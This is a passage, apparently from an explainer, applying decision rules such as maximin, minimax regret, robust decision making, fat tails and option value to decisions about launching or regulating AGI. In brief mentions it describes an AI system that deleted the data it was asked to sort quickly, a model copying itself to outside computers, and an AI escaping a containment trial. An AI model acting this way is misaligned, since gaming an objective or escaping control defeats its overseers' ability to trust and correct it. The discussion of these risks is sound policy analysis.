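| Worst outcome (maximin) | −1,000 | −1,000 | **0** |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1,000 | 1,000 | **100** |
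| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | −450 | −455 | **0** |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.95 | **45** | 35.5 | 0 |
| Lowest expected utility, *m* at most 5% | −10 | **30.5** | 0 |
| Lowest expected utility, *m* at most 10% | −10 | −19 | **0** |

If a safe launch were worth a million, maximin would give the same answer but minimax regret would not. If launching a safe system were worth 2,000 without tests and 1,990 after them, never launching would have the highest maximum regret. The other two options would tie at 1,000, even though testing would reduce the value of a safe launch by only 10 and could prevent a disaster.

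The Hurwicz rule does worse, because it ranks launching above testing. Both options have the same worst outcome, and launching has a slightly better best outcome, so the hazards that tests would catch don't affect the ranking. This is a serious flaw in a rule for deciding about AI, where most proposed safeguards would make a disaster less likely without ruling it out.

Disasters prevented by testing count in its favor only under maxmin expected utility. This rule is also the second step of Stewart's procedure, but used alone it would keep the licensing compromise that Stewart's first step eliminates. As with Stewart's procedure, though, one high estimate can determine the choice.

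### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Defenders of maximin recommend it only in special circumstances. As a general rule it seems far too cautious, since anyone who followed it every day would never cross a road. Sunstein describes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows how likely each outcome is, most people would take the second option.

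Gardiner's conditions for using maximin come from John Rawls, who used the rule in a theory of justice:

1. The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
2. The person cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the person can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every disaster they can imagine.

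AGI largely meets the first condition. Experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from about zero to over 95%, and nobody has a good way to choose between them. But a particular release may not meet the condition. If a company makes a small improvement to a model that millions of people already use, it may have good reason to put the risk of catastrophe below some very low figure.

The third condition is easy to meet if AGI could kill everyone or permanently take away people's control of their future. Whether the threat is realistic is more controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, while many researchers in the field consider it one of the likelier outcomes. Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic requires judging it very improbable, so even maximin needs a rough probability before anyone can use it.

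The second condition is the hardest for AGI to meet. Gardiner argues that climate policy meets it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein disagrees even about climate, because much higher energy prices would push people into poverty. He also thinks that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean giving up "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. If AGI could cure most major diseases, people with those diseases would care about losing it.

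A delay of a year or two comes closer to meeting the condition than a permanent ban, because it postpones most of the gains instead of giving them up. But a delay doesn't guarantee any minimum, since the catastrophe could still happen when development resumes. Maximin supports a delay only if people use the time to remove the danger. The case for a permanent ban rests on the claim that life without AGI is good enough, which a healthy person in a rich country may find much easier to accept than someone who is dying.

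### Maximin as a rule for regulators

Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments should use maximin for AI, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued on their blog, *AI Snake Oil*, that estimates of extinction risk from AI were too unreliable to justify restrictions. Tokson replies that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetically modified organisms without precise probabilities. Tokson thinks regulators should apply maximin to a new technology when its costs and benefits are uncertain and catastrophe is a realistic possibility, instead of waiting for better estimates.

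Tokson also denies that experts are making up their estimates. People can break extinction by AI into steps, look for precedents for each one, and multiply the probabilities. AI already beats people at chess and Go, which is some evidence about whether it will surpass them at everything. One AI system deleted the data it was supposed to sort quickly, which is evidence about whether AI will share people's aims. The species that humans have driven to extinction show what can happen to less capable ones.

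These precedents make the threat realistic, but they don't give a usable probability. Suppose someone puts the chance of superintelligence at 50–90%, the chance that it has harmful aims at 10–50%, and the chance that it then causes extinction at 5–50%. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.25%, and multiplying the high ones gives 22.5%. Each range might be defensible, but the results differ by a factor of 90.

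Tokson's strongest evidence is a survey in which Tokson says most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey found much lower medians. The larger difficulty is that Tokson needs these estimates to be reliable enough to show a substantial risk, but too unreliable for regulators to use in calculating expected utility. That position is coherent if the surveys show only that the threat is realistic, which is all Gardiner requires.

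Maximin also doesn't support SB 1047, the California bill Tokson praised, which would have required basic safety measures from developers of the most advanced models. Such measures can make a catastrophe less likely, but one could still happen. The worst case is as bad with the bill as without it, so maximin ranks the two equally, just as it ranks testing no higher than launching at once. If maximin favors any regulation here, it favors a ban. Tokson's conclusion fits maxmin expected utility better, because that rule counts a reduction in risk in a safeguard's favor.

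Sunstein is more cautious about maximin. One objection is that the rule is trivial when precaution is nearly free and hard to defend when precaution is expensive. Everyone would pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe. But Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends whatever it takes to eliminate one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the very likely hazards. For example, a country could spend its whole safety budget on AGI and be unable to respond to an ordinary flu pandemic.

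Economists have also objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks the objection is wrong when people have no probabilities, but partly right when they know the probability lies within a low range. If they know the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, following maximin means ignoring that information and treating the chance as if it were 50%.

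Before regulators use maximin to reject an option, Sunstein would have them ask how much worse its worst case is than the alternative's, and how much they would lose by rejecting it. They can often answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose a new technology could yield net benefits of $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, but a government can easily afford to lose $10 million. Sometimes one choice is better across the full range of estimates. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even at the lowest estimate. Some AI safeguards may pass this test, but a ban on AGI does not, because both its costs and its benefits could be enormous.

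Sunstein still allows for strong protective measures, including for AI, when a catastrophe is possible, nobody knows its probability and it would be imprudent to wait to learn more. If people take too many precautions as a result, Sunstein considers the peace of mind worth it.

### When every option could end in catastrophe

Never launching was the safe choice in the example only because its outcome was always 0. Suppose there is a fourth state, in which the developer's system is safe and would prevent a disaster with a loss of 1,000. The disaster might be an engineered pandemic or a dangerous system from a less careful company.

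| Act | Safe | Hazard that tests would find | Hazard that tests would miss | Safe, and would prevent a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Wait and test | 90 | −10 | −1,000 | 90 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

Every option now has a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin ranks them equally. If the worst outcome of never launching were −1,001, maximin would rule that option out, and if it were −999, maximin would require it. Nobody could measure the harm of two catastrophes precisely enough to tell which figure is right.

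A common fix is to break ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes. These are −1,000 for launching, −10 for testing and 0 for never launching, so the developer never launches. But suppose the developer splits the fourth state in two according to whether the disaster comes from a pandemic or a rival's AI. Never launching now leads to −1,000 in two states, so its second-worst outcome is also −1,000, and the developer chooses testing. The choice has changed only because the developer described the same possibilities in more detail.

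Minimax regret gives a clearer answer. It now rules out never launching, which has a regret of 1,100 in the fourth state, compared with a largest regret of 1,000 for the other two options. Adding one disaster that AI could prevent is enough to reverse the rule's result, however unlikely that disaster is. Supporters and opponents of AGI can each get the conclusion they want from a worst-case rule by adding a suitable catastrophe to the list.

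### Ord's objection to minimizing regret

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks people often plan for AGI to minimize how foolish they might feel later. In the 80,000 Hours Podcast's *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. If AI transformed the world just as the publisher was typesetting the manuscript, the author would bitterly regret having started. Ord says the book can still be worth writing. If there is a 20% chance that such AI arrives within five years and makes the book pointless, the book loses about 20% of its expected value. After the same 20% reduction, a long project with ten times the impact of a short one would still be worth eight times as much.

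Ord adds that no textbook on rationality recommends avoiding the chance of feeling like a "chump". The people he criticizes count only the regret of having acted in vain. Minimax regret, a rule found in many textbooks, also counts the regret of having missed something better. Suppose the short project achieves 1 whatever happens, and the long one achieves 10 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. The largest possible regret is 1 for the long project and 9 for the short one, so minimax regret recommends the long project, as Ord does.

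Minimax regret is reasonable when nobody has useful probabilities, but the objection makes it hard to defend when people do have them, because the rule doesn't use them. If AI were 99% likely to arrive early, the long project would have an expected value of only 0.1, yet following the rule would still mean choosing it. Similarly, in the original launch example, following the rule would mean never launching, even if the chance of a missed hazard were one in a million.

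Ord doesn't want people to treat uncertainty as permission to assume whatever suits them. If experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within a year or in ten, the nearby town should prepare for both. It needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a formal method for this kind of planning. Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, developed it for problems such as water supply and climate change. Analysts test each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them, instead of forecasting the future and finding the best policy for it. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the usual "predict-then-act" approach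 fails under deep uncertainty because people either cannot agree on a forecast and do nothing, or trust a forecast and are unprepared when it is wrong.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-step method that analysts repeat as often as necessary. A small version of the launch decision illustrates the steps.

To structure the decision, the people involved agree on the options, the uncertainties and what counts as success. Suppose the options are to launch at once, test first, test and then run a small trial, or never launch. The trial delays the benefits further, so a safe system launched after one is worth 80. There is an 8% chance of a hazard that tests would find. Nobody knows whether the chance of a hazard that tests would miss is 1%, 5% or 15%, whether the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 or 10,000, or whether a trial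 would limit that loss to 50.

**Generate cases.** The analysts calculate how each option performs under every combination of these assumptions. This example has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 futures, but a real study would use a computer model to test many more.

The next step is to find the vulnerabilities by looking for what the failures have in common. Testing followed by a trial has a negative expected utility in four of the 12 futures. In all four, the trial fails to contain the harm, and either a catastrophe reduces utility by 10,000 or the chance of a missed hazard is 15%.

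**Compare the trade-offs.** Knowing this weakness, the analysts can design a better option. One possibility is to run the trial only if the developer can show that the system could not escape it, and otherwise never launch. If the developer can always tell, the results are as follows:

| Option | Futures with no expected loss | Futures with an expected gain of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
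| Test first | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Test, then run a trial | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Never launch | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Run the trial only if it can contain the harm | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

No option is best in both columns. People who mainly want to avoid a loss would choose the last option over an unconditional trial, while those who want a worthwhile gain in as many futures as possible would choose the trial. The method makes this disagreement easier to see, but people still have to settle it.

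The results also depend on which futures the analysts include. If they included twice as many futures in which the trial fails to contain the harm, the unconditional trial would avoid a loss in 10 of 18 futures (56%) instead of 8 of 12 (67%), although nothing about the AI would have changed. A share of futures is not a probability, and treating it as one would bring back the principle of insufficient reason. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. More scenarios help only if the model that produces them is realistic, and nobody has a tested model of how AGI would affect society.

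The method is most useful for finding out what a policy depends on. In this example, people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can agree that they need to know whether a trial can contain a dangerous system. Lempert (2025) claims more broadly in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that working through several models together could repair the "fractured conversations" between experts, decision-makers and the public.

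Mengesha applies the same thinking to leading AI companies' published safety policies. These already set triggers for action, such as strengthening security once a model reaches a certain capability level. But each company's triggers mostly concern its own models and treat each type of hazard separately. They don't cover a case in which a model copies itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself further, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is.

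Mengesha proposes a public registry of such scenarios, in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their response plans for each one. A regulator could then spot gaps, for example if a company's plan relied on a cloud provider to shut down servers and the provider had no plan to do so. Companies might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. They could disagree about how likely each scenario was and still file useful plans. But the registry could only include scenarios that somebody had thought of.

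### Outcomes nobody has thought of

All the rules above start from a list of possible states. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, try to relax this requirement. They give each state a number between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list, whereas standard decision theory treats a state as either on the list or impossible. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1, so someone can take one state more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

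They then multiply the regret in each state by that state's weight. Suppose the developer gives full weight to "safe" and "hazard that tests would find", but a weight of 0.05 to "hazard that tests would miss". The largest weighted regret is 1,000 for launching, 50 for testing and 100 for never launching, so the developer tests first. If the weight on "hazard that tests would miss" were above 0.1, the developer would choose never to launch.

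The same adjustment doesn't work for maximin. If every outcome has positive utility, a state with a weight of zero gets a weighted utility of zero, which is lower than the weighted utility of any possible state. The impossible state then becomes the worst case for every option, and all the options tie.

Dominitz and Manski allow for unawareness by adding one more state, which stands for everything nobody has thought of. Its outcomes are unknown by definition, so the decision maker only sets limits on how much better one option could be than another. They illustrate the idea with a 2013 argument for precaution by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. In their argument, some options are more exposed to surprises than others. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will make the exposed options look better than they are, which is a reason to favor the safer ones.

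Suppose the developer gives the unforeseen state a weight of 0.05 and thinks launching, with or without tests, could be up to 1,000 worse than never launching. The weighted regret of testing in this state is 50, and testing remains the best choice. If launching could be up to 5,000 worse, the weighted regret is 250, and the developer should never launch.

A weighted version of expected utility may not give an answer. With the original probabilities as weights, testing is better than never launching by 60.2 in the listed states. If launching would be between 100 and 5,000 worse in the unforeseen state, including that state adds between 5 and 250 to the case for never launching, so either option could come out ahead.

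These calculations assume that surprises can only count against launching. If an unforeseen benefit could also make launching up to 5,000 better, never launching would have a weighted regret of 250 too, and minimax regret would end in a tie. AI has brought pleasant surprises as well as unpleasant ones. As Ord recalls on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, people who worried about AI 15 years ago feared that there would be no chance to teach it what humans care about, but language models have since learned a great deal about that from books. Stopping development could have unforeseen consequences too, though people at least have some experience of a world without AGI.

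Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether people find these weights useful in practice. Choosing a weight for something nobody has imagined seems no easier than choosing a probability for it. The limit on how bad a surprise could be matters just as much. Someone who refuses to set a limit will never launch, because any weight above zero then makes the regret from launching unlimited.

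## When the worst outcome is extinction

Unlimited losses cause trouble for expected utility too, but it can recommend strong precaution by itself when losses are large and finite. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, cites US judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. With that estimate and no extra margin for safety, removing a 1% chance of extinction has an expected value of $6 trillion, and removing a one-in-a-million chance has an expected value of $600 million.

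### Fat tails

Phillips-Robins contrasts human height with share prices. About 95% of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3, and nobody has ever reached 9 feet. Between 1871 and 2021, US share prices rose by as much as 50.3% in a month and fell by as much as 26.4%. If they had followed a bell curve, as height does, the largest rise would have been about 16% and the largest fall about 15%. Share prices, like pandemics and wars, have a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an event shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the event gets more extreme.

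Fat tails can make an average loss hard to estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and a disaster ten times as deadly is always a tenth as likely. Each size of disaster then adds 10 deaths to the expected loss, and the total keeps growing as larger disasters are included, unless there is a largest possible disaster.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) proved what he called a "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

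**Limited data leave a fat tail.** People use a finite number of observations to estimate how widely outcomes vary, so the true spread may be wider than they think. Suppose losses follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a loss of 6 or more is then about one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation is 2, that chance rises to about one in 74,000. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution. More data make the tail thinner, but it always stays fatter than a bell curve's.

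**Extra consumption is worth more as consumption falls.** With a standard utility function, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. This value, called marginal utility, rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Deeper collapses are less likely, but in a fat tail their probability falls too slowly to offset the rise in marginal utility. The value today of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption can then be infinite. Taken literally, this means that society should give up nearly everything it has to insure itself against a collapse.

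Weitzman did not take the result literally, but drew the practical lesson that a cost-benefit analysis of a possible catastrophe may depend mostly on extreme outcomes, which people know least about. The article lists "runaway computer systems" among a few other catastrophes that might deserve the same treatment, though Weitzman considered climate change more worrying.

### Where to cap the loss

The economist William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman's dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions, one of which concerns the utility function. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, they should pay however small the chance of impact, because the function treats having nothing left as infinitely bad. If extinction is extremely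 bad but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite.

The theorem also applies only if the tail is very fat. Nordhaus studied falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He found that a simplified version of the theorem would apply only if people were about twice as averse to risk as economists usually assume. But humanity survived all these disasters, so they are weak evidence about extinction. Nordhaus also objects that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, for example, the damage they would do should not affect anyone's decisions.

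Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed these criticisms and found that only the one about the utility function holds up, because changes to Weitzman's model can answer the others. But Millner also complicated that criticism by showing that a society can end up treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad even though each of its members considers the loss finite.

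Weitzman's answer, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), was that capping the loss removes the infinity but leaves a result that depends heavily on the cap. The original article sets the cap with a number, λ, for how much people value survival. If λ is 100, a typical figure for one person's life, people would want about 1% more consumption to accept a 0.01% greater chance of death. Weitzman thought λ for a whole civilization was presumably much higher. With the article's utility function, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability *q* of extinction is:

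*q*λ / (1 + *q*λ)

| Value of survival (λ) | 0.005% risk | 0.5% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 83% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 98% | 99.8% |

For a risk of 0.005%, the justified payment ranges from a trivial sum to a third of all consumption, depending on λ, which nobody can measure. For a risk of 5%, which is within the range of expert estimates for AI, even the lowest value of λ justifies an enormous payment. The formula assumes that the payment removes the whole risk, and it leaves out the benefits people would lose without AGI.

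### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that no benefit can justify a risk of ruin. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the table. If each gamble carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* gambles is:

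(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Taking a 1% risk of extinction 100 times leaves a 37% chance of survival, and taking it 500 times leaves less than 1%. Anyone who finds one such gamble reasonable has the same reason to accept the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

They apply this only to harm that could spread through a whole system. A careless pedestrian may die but won't kill everyone else, so the rule does not forbid crossing roads. They would allow small amounts of nuclear power for the same reason, but would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably. Weitzman, who was just as concerned about fat tails, thought a disaster from such crops extremely unlikely because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. Anyone using the ruin argument therefore still has to judge which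 risks of ruin are real.

Not building AGI may also leave people exposed to other dangers. Suppose nuclear war, pandemics and other threats add up to a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Without AGI, humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years is then 37%. If AGI could remove those threats, building it might improve the odds even if it carried a 1% risk of extinction. Taleb and colleagues distrust such interventions because they often create new dangers, and would rather remove the cause of the threat. That is a reason to doubt that AGI would make people safer, but the existing risks remain.

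### One gamble or many

The figure of 37% assumes that the risks are independent and never get smaller. Suppose developers build 100 AGI systems, and the first has a 1% chance of causing extinction:

| How the risks are related | Chance of surviving all 100 |
|---|---|
| Each system has a separate 1% risk | 37% |
| The risk halves with each new system | 98% |
| All the systems share a single 1% risk | 99% |

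The first row fits a world where every new system can fail in its own way. The second fits one where developers learn from each system or use a safe AGI to help control the next. In the third, there is a 1% chance that current training methods cannot produce a controllable AGI at all, in which case the first system causes the disaster. Otherwise, no system does.

AGI probably combines all three. Companies use similar methods, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. But each generation of AI is more capable than the last, so surviving a weaker system is limited evidence that a stronger one is safe. The first AGI could also end the series, either by causing extinction or by making its successors safe. Precautions before the first launch matter most if the risk comes mainly from that system, but if every system brings a new risk, precautions need to continue for as long as anyone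 builds AGI.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large but unlikely loss can justify precautions, an astronomically large one might justify them even when its probability is absurdly small. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day, and offers to use magic to repay him. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which makes the expected return 100 happy days for giving up one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of vast gains or losses determine a choice.

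Phillips-Robins gives a less fanciful example. Some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator had a minute chance of creating a "strangelet", a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. Suppose the chance was one in a billion. If the loss from extinction is $600 trillion, Posner's figure, the expected loss is only $600,000. But someone who counted all future generations might put the loss from extinction a million times higher. The expected loss would then be $600 billion, which could be enough to justify banning accelerators.

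It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems unreasonable. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten but makes the ticket 0.1% less likely to work. Every trade looks worthwhile, yet after 50,000 trades the person will almost certainly die that night. Taking every trade is "reckless", while stopping is "timid" and means at some point refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to give up transitivity and deny that the last ticket is better than the first. The same problem arises with years of suffering.

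### Remedies for fanaticism

A simple remedy is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks down to zero. But any cut-off is arbitrary. If a safeguard reduced a risk from 1.1 in a million to 0.9 in a million, an agency using the one-in-a-million cut-off would count the whole risk as gone.

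Another remedy is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing is worth more than a million happy days, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. But once an outcome is close to the limit, making it much worse hardly counts. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that harm works this way, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

Phillips-Robins would ask for a plausible explanation of how the outcome could happen, and give extravagant claims a lower probability. Pascal at first does the same with the mugger's promises, giving him a 1-in-1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money in the wallet but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much. If every tenfold increase in a promise makes it twenty times less believable, larger promises are worth less than smaller ones. The probability may not always fall this fast, but the approach gives officials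 a reason to distrust a calculation that depends on an enormous payoff. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) goes further, arguing that decision theory breaks down when values are huge and that people can then ignore it without being irrational.

These remedies make little difference in the case of AGI if the chance of catastrophe is several percent or more, as many experts estimate. No sensible cut-off for ignoring unlikely outcomes is that high, and a limit on how bad extinction can be would still leave a large expected loss. Researchers have also described ways extinction could happen.

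A particular decision should be judged by how much it changes the risk. If a safety rule reduced the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.99%, the difference would be one in 10,000, which is worth $60 billion at Posner's price. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Pascal's mugging* compares some efforts that critics call muggings to voting, which people consider reasonable even though one vote rarely decides an election.

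The charge of fanaticism is fair against someone who thinks extinction by AI is almost impossible but would ban AGI because trillions of future lives might be at stake. It is equally fair against someone who would rush to build AGI for a tiny chance of trillions of happy lives.

### Catastrophic risk in official cost-benefit analysis

US agencies assess the costs and benefits of new regulations using Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. In a 2022 essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins noted that no public assessment of this kind had tried to value the regulation of misaligned AI. Phillips-Robins proposed that agencies keep quantifying catastrophic risks, but take account of fat tails. Whenever a result depends on a very small probability of an enormous cost or benefit, the agency would also have to justify the policy in words. A separate executive order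 would require agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work.

Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle as an alternative, partly because maximin gives policymakers no way to choose between pandemic policies when none rules out the worst case. Phillips-Robins also calls deep uncertainty "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking", because every policy, even doing nothing, is an implicit bet.

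But a regulator's choice does not show what probability they assign to harm. If the threshold for restricting an AI system is a 9.1% chance of harm, a regulator who permits it is acting as if the chance is lower. They might think it is 9% or one in a billion, or they might have no estimate at all.

Agencies can still use cost-benefit analysis without settling on one probability. Weitzman recommends that economists try many assumptions about extreme outcomes and explain to policymakers how the results change. Officials who disagree about whether the total risk is 1% or 20% might still agree that a safety rule would reduce it by enough to be worth the cost. The agency would have to explain in its written justification how the rule would achieve that reduction.

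## The value of waiting when a step cannot be undone

Cost-benefit analysis often compares doing something now with never doing it. Usually people can also wait, learn more and then decide. If a step is irreversible, being able to decide later has a value of its own, called option value. An analysis that leaves it out will recommend too many irreversible steps.

### The irreversibility effect

The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from the economist Claude Henry, who published a similar result the same year. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, a planner has to decide whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, but a planner who waits can still develop the land later, when people know more about what it is worth. The planner should therefore lean further towards preservation than the expected costs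 and benefits alone suggest.

Information helps only someone who can still act on it. A planner who has waited can develop the land after good news and keep it wild after bad news, while one who has already developed it can't act on either. The argument applies even to a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average result. Sunstein's irreversible-harm principle rests on the same reasoning.

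The effect does not rule out irreversible steps. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the original article's point that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of development, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

### The launch decision with perfect tests

The earlier example of a developer with a new AI system shows how large the effect can be. Suppose for now that tests find every hazard, and let *p* be the probability that the system has one. The expected utilities are:

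- Launch now: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*
- Wait and test: 90(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 90 − 100*p*

Waiting is better once *p* exceeds 1%.

| Chance of a hazard | Launch now | Wait and test | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **94.5** | 89.5 | 0 |
| 1% | **89** | **89** | 0 |
| 5% | 45 | **85** | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | **80** | 0 |

A developer facing a 5% chance of a hazard should launch now only if it cannot launch later, in which case an expected payoff of 45 is better than nothing.

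Heyes and Kapur (2023), in *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible*, give general formulas for the two thresholds. Let τ be the benefit lost by delaying, η the benefit that would remain, and ω the value of what the project might destroy. If the choice is now or never, a risk-neutral planner should go ahead when the probability of harm is at most (τ + η)/ω. If the planner can defer the decision, the limit falls to τ/(ω − η).

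In the launch example, τ is 10 and η is 90. The value at risk, ω, is 1,100, the difference between gaining 100 and losing 1,000. The thresholds are 9.1% and 0.99%. The lower one is 0.99% rather than 1% because Heyes and Kapur's planner loses nothing on a project that never goes ahead, while the developer loses 10 by testing a system and then shelving it. For Heyes and Kapur, a planner who waits when the probability is between the two thresholds is applying the precautionary principle.

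Fisher and Hanemann measure the value of learning separately. If the chance of a hazard is 5% and the developer waits but learns nothing before launching, the expected utility is 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.5, which is 9.5 less than launching at once. Tests raise the value of waiting from 35.5 to 85. The difference of 49.5 is the quasi-option value, the value waiting gains because the developer will learn something before deciding. Fisher and Hanemann compare it to a tax on development. If a developer who ignored the prospect of learning had to pay 49.5 to launch now, they would make the right choice and wait.

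Quasi-option value is never negative, but it can be too small to change the decision. At a 0.5% chance of a hazard, it is only 4.95, while waiting without learning would be 9.95 worse than launching, so the developer should still launch. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly to correct the economist A. M. Freeman, who had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative because he confused it with the overall gain from waiting.

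### Hazards that tests miss

Real tests would miss some hazards. If *d* is the share of hazards that tests find, the gain from waiting over launching at once is:

990*pd* + 10*p* − 10

| Share of hazards that tests find | Gain from waiting if *p* is 5% | Waiting beats launching if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 1% |
| 80% | 30.1 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 15.3 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 4.8% |
| 10% | −4.6 | 9.2% |

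Even tests that miss half of all hazards justify a delay at fairly low probabilities, but tests that find only a tenth of them never do. With such poor tests, waiting is better than launching at once only when *p* is above 9.2%, and never launching is already the best choice when *p* is above 9.1%. Below 9.1%, the developer should launch at once.

Tests are likely to find some kinds of hazard more often than others. A few months of testing might show that a system helps people make weapons, but probably not what happens to a society that has relied on the system for twenty years.

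### What a delay must offer

Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. The OECD lists the chance to gather new information as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If nobody could learn more about whether AGI is controllable, a delay would postpone the risk without reducing it.

For waiting to be valuable, people must also be able to learn without taking the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If information comes only from development, the case for some development is stronger. But they think the main uncertainty is more often about what development would destroy, such as plants with unknown medical uses, which biologists can study without developing the land. Both kinds of learning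 apply to AI. Researchers can study existing models during a pause, but they may not discover how people come to depend on AGI until people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that people learn about in both ways.

Waiting for test results also helps only if they can change the decision. Suppose tests find 80% of hazards, but pressure to launch leads the company to ignore half of the bad results. A hazard that the company finds and ignores does as much damage as one it never found, so the tests are only as useful as tests that find 40%. At a 5% chance of a hazard, the gain from waiting falls from 30.1 to 10.3. If the company would ignore every bad result, testing is a pure loss. Committing in advance to act on the results can therefore be as valuable as improving the test.

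Finally, the option has to last. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when businesses should adopt AI, cites a warning that a series of decisions is an option in the economic sense only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision still to make.

Heyes and Kapur study one way an option can disappear. An organization can carry out only so many projects at once, and new ones keep arriving. If it postpones a project, it may never return to it, or may do so only by delaying a better one. Deciding early and "keeping the desk clear" therefore has an advantage, which grows with the expected importance of future projects. A company that shelves an AI model for a year may find its engineers all busy with the next one.

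In the launch example, with perfect tests and a 5% chance of a hazard, waiting is better than launching unless there is more than a 47% chance that the developer never returns to the system. This assumes that nothing worse happens in the meantime. If a careless rival might launch first, waiting could be worth much less.

### When more science justifies less use now

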